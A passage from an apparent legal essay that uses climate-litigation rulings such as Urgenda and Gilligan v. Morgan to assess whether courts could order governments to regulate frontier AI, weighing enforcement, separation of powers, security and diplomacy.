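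| *Future Generations v. Colombia* (2018) | Make plans to stop deforestation in the Amazon | Officials held consultations but took little action |
| *PSB v. Brazil* (2022) | Restart a climate fund | The government restarted it after 13 months, following a change of president |
| *Citizen Action v. New York* (2025) | Issue overdue regulations by February 2026 | The state appealed, which suspended the order, and had issued none by June 2026 |

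Governments seem most likely to comply when one body can do what the court wants in a single step, such as restarting a fund or adding targets to an Act. Stopping deforestation takes many ministries and local authorities, and some of those in Colombia lacked the expertise. This is a small group of cases, and judges may choose easy orders when they expect resistance, so the pattern is only suggestive. If it holds for AI, a government would be much more likely to obey an order to publish a testing standard than one to keep AI under control.

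Politics matters as much as the wording of the court order. The Brazilian fund needed a new national president. In South Korea, Youn Sejong, a lawyer for the young claimants, thinks the government's 2035 target, a cut in emissions of 53 to 61%, would have been weaker without the ruling. As their lawyer he is not neutral, but the judgment does seem to have influenced the upper end of that range. In Germany, campaigners have filed new cases to enforce earlier rulings.

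A government can also comply with a court order without achieving what the order was meant to achieve. Mayer (2023), in *The Contribution of Urgenda to the Mitigation of Climate Change*, argues that the few measures the Netherlands took because of the order were not the main reason it met its target. He thinks they were too late and too rushed, and probably increased the world's long-term emissions slightly. Part of the problem, which Lando also raises, is that the EU caps total emissions from power stations and large factories and lets companies trade permits, so if a Dutch plant closes, a plant in another country can use its permits. The Supreme Court thought nobody had adequately documented this effect.

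It is hard to prove that *Urgenda* raised global emissions, and the judgment also encouraged claimants in other countries, whose effect is hard to measure. But the mechanism Lando describes would be a real danger with AI. If a court gave a government one year to make developers safer, the government might comply most quickly by driving them abroad.

Courts do have some means of enforcement. France's highest administrative court reviews the government's progress after a ruling. In a case about air pollution, it ordered the state to pay €10 million in 2021 for failing to comply, then €20 million in 2022, though most of the first payment went to other public bodies and so stayed within the public sector. In some countries a judge can also jail an official for contempt, but no judge can jail legislators for how they vote.

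When governments openly ignore court orders, the damage may extend beyond the case. *Let the Courts Decide?* (Bookman, Doyle and colleagues, 2025) describes climate litigation as a useful addition to democratic politics, but warns that relying too much on judges can provoke a backlash and that unenforced rulings can make people disillusioned with democracy. A court that issues an order it cannot enforce may therefore have less influence in later cases.

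### The objection at each strength of order

In the weakest kind of order, a court requires an agency to explain why it has not regulated AI. If a statute makes the agency responsible for that regulation, none of the four claims has much force. The legislature has already given the agency authority, the judge only has to review the agency's reasons, and the agency can comply by giving better ones. An order setting a deadline for the agency to answer a petition is almost as modest.

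An order for an independent assessment of the danger goes a little further. It costs money and may embarrass ministers, but it leaves them free not to act on the results. The main difficulty is finding legal authority for the order, since the claimant must still show that the government has a duty to investigate, such as the one the Strasbourg court found in the Romanian gold mine case.

The next kind of order would require the government or parliament to set a safety standard, without saying what the standard should be. British courts cannot make this order, and American federal courts almost certainly would not. German, Korean and South African courts could. The judges would be ruling that the absence of a standard is unlawful, which is a serious step, but politicians would still decide how safe AI has to be.

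The objection is decisive when judges must decide how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a court orders that from 2029 no company may release a frontier model with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping human control. The government could still choose the means, as in *Urgenda*, but governments have never agreed on that limit, so unelected judges would be setting it for everyone.

If governments agreed on a threshold, a court could enforce it much more easily. Whether the separation-of-powers objection succeeds therefore depends on what politicians have already promised, and that could change. The prospect of enforcement may also make some governments reluctant to promise anything specific.

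A judge could check compliance with a cap on training compute fairly easily, but the cap would raise the problem Fuller illustrated with a spider web, where changing one part affects all the others. Developers might respond by shifting computing power from training models to running them, or by training several smaller models that work together. Hospitals might want an exemption for medical research, and universities might want one too. Each exemption would create a new way around the cap. A regulator could adjust the rule every few months, but a judge would have to wait for somebody to sue again.

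### Security, diplomacy and speed

AI's military importance is one feature that strengthens the objection, even when the order is modest. After Ohio National Guard soldiers shot dead four students at Kent State University in 1970, other students asked a federal court to supervise the Guard's training. The Supreme Court refused by five votes to four in *Gilligan v. Morgan* (1973), because the constitution leaves military training to the elected branches and judges know little about it. A government could make the same argument against an order that restricts models its armed forces use. The court could exempt military models, but an army may plan supplies with the same model that a bank uses to write code.

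The lawyer Lucas Bergkamp, whom Lando cites, objected to *Urgenda* that judges who read "real and immediate risk" so broadly might end up deciding how much to spend on defence. This sounds far-fetched for climate policy but is more plausible for frontier AI, where an order about safety could amount to an order about defence.

Judges review how governments respond to security threats, but they tend to defer on whether a threat exists. After the attacks of September 2001, the United Kingdom detained foreign terrorism suspects without trial. In 2004 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held that this violated their rights, and Parliament replaced the law within months. But eight of the nine judges accepted the government's view that there was an emergency. Someone who wants a court to order AI regulation needs the judges to find a threat that ministers deny. Some of the evidence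 may also be secret, such as government tests of whether a model helps to design weapons.

Foreign relations raise a similar objection. The EPA's argument about climate negotiations failed in 2007 only because the Clean Air Act did not allow the agency to rely on that reason. Without a statute, a judge would probably give the argument more weight. In *Establishing a Governmental Duty of Care for Climate Change Mitigation*, Van Zeben (2015) asked how the first *Urgenda* order would affect international negotiations. A government might argue that it would restrict its own AI developers only if rival countries did the same, and that a court order to act first would weaken its bargaining position.

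The slowness of courts is a reason for them not to order fixed numbers, because a cap on training compute would soon be out of date and a court might take years to change it. Legislatures are slow too, so this is more a reason to let a regulator set the number than to leave it to parliament.

Finally, many of the most advanced developers are outside the jurisdiction of any given court, and only a treaty could cover them all. Judges are very reluctant to order diplomacy. In *Canada v. Khadr* (2010), the Supreme Court of Canada found that Canadian officials had violated the rights of Omar Khadr, a citizen whom American forces had captured when he was 15, by questioning him at Guantánamo Bay. But it refused to order the government to ask for his return. It only declared the violation and left ministers to decide how to respond. The government asked the United States not to use what Khadr had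 told the Canadian officials, and he did not return to Canada until 2012. A court that found a duty to seek an AI treaty would probably do no more than declare that the government had breached it, because the court cannot make another country negotiate.
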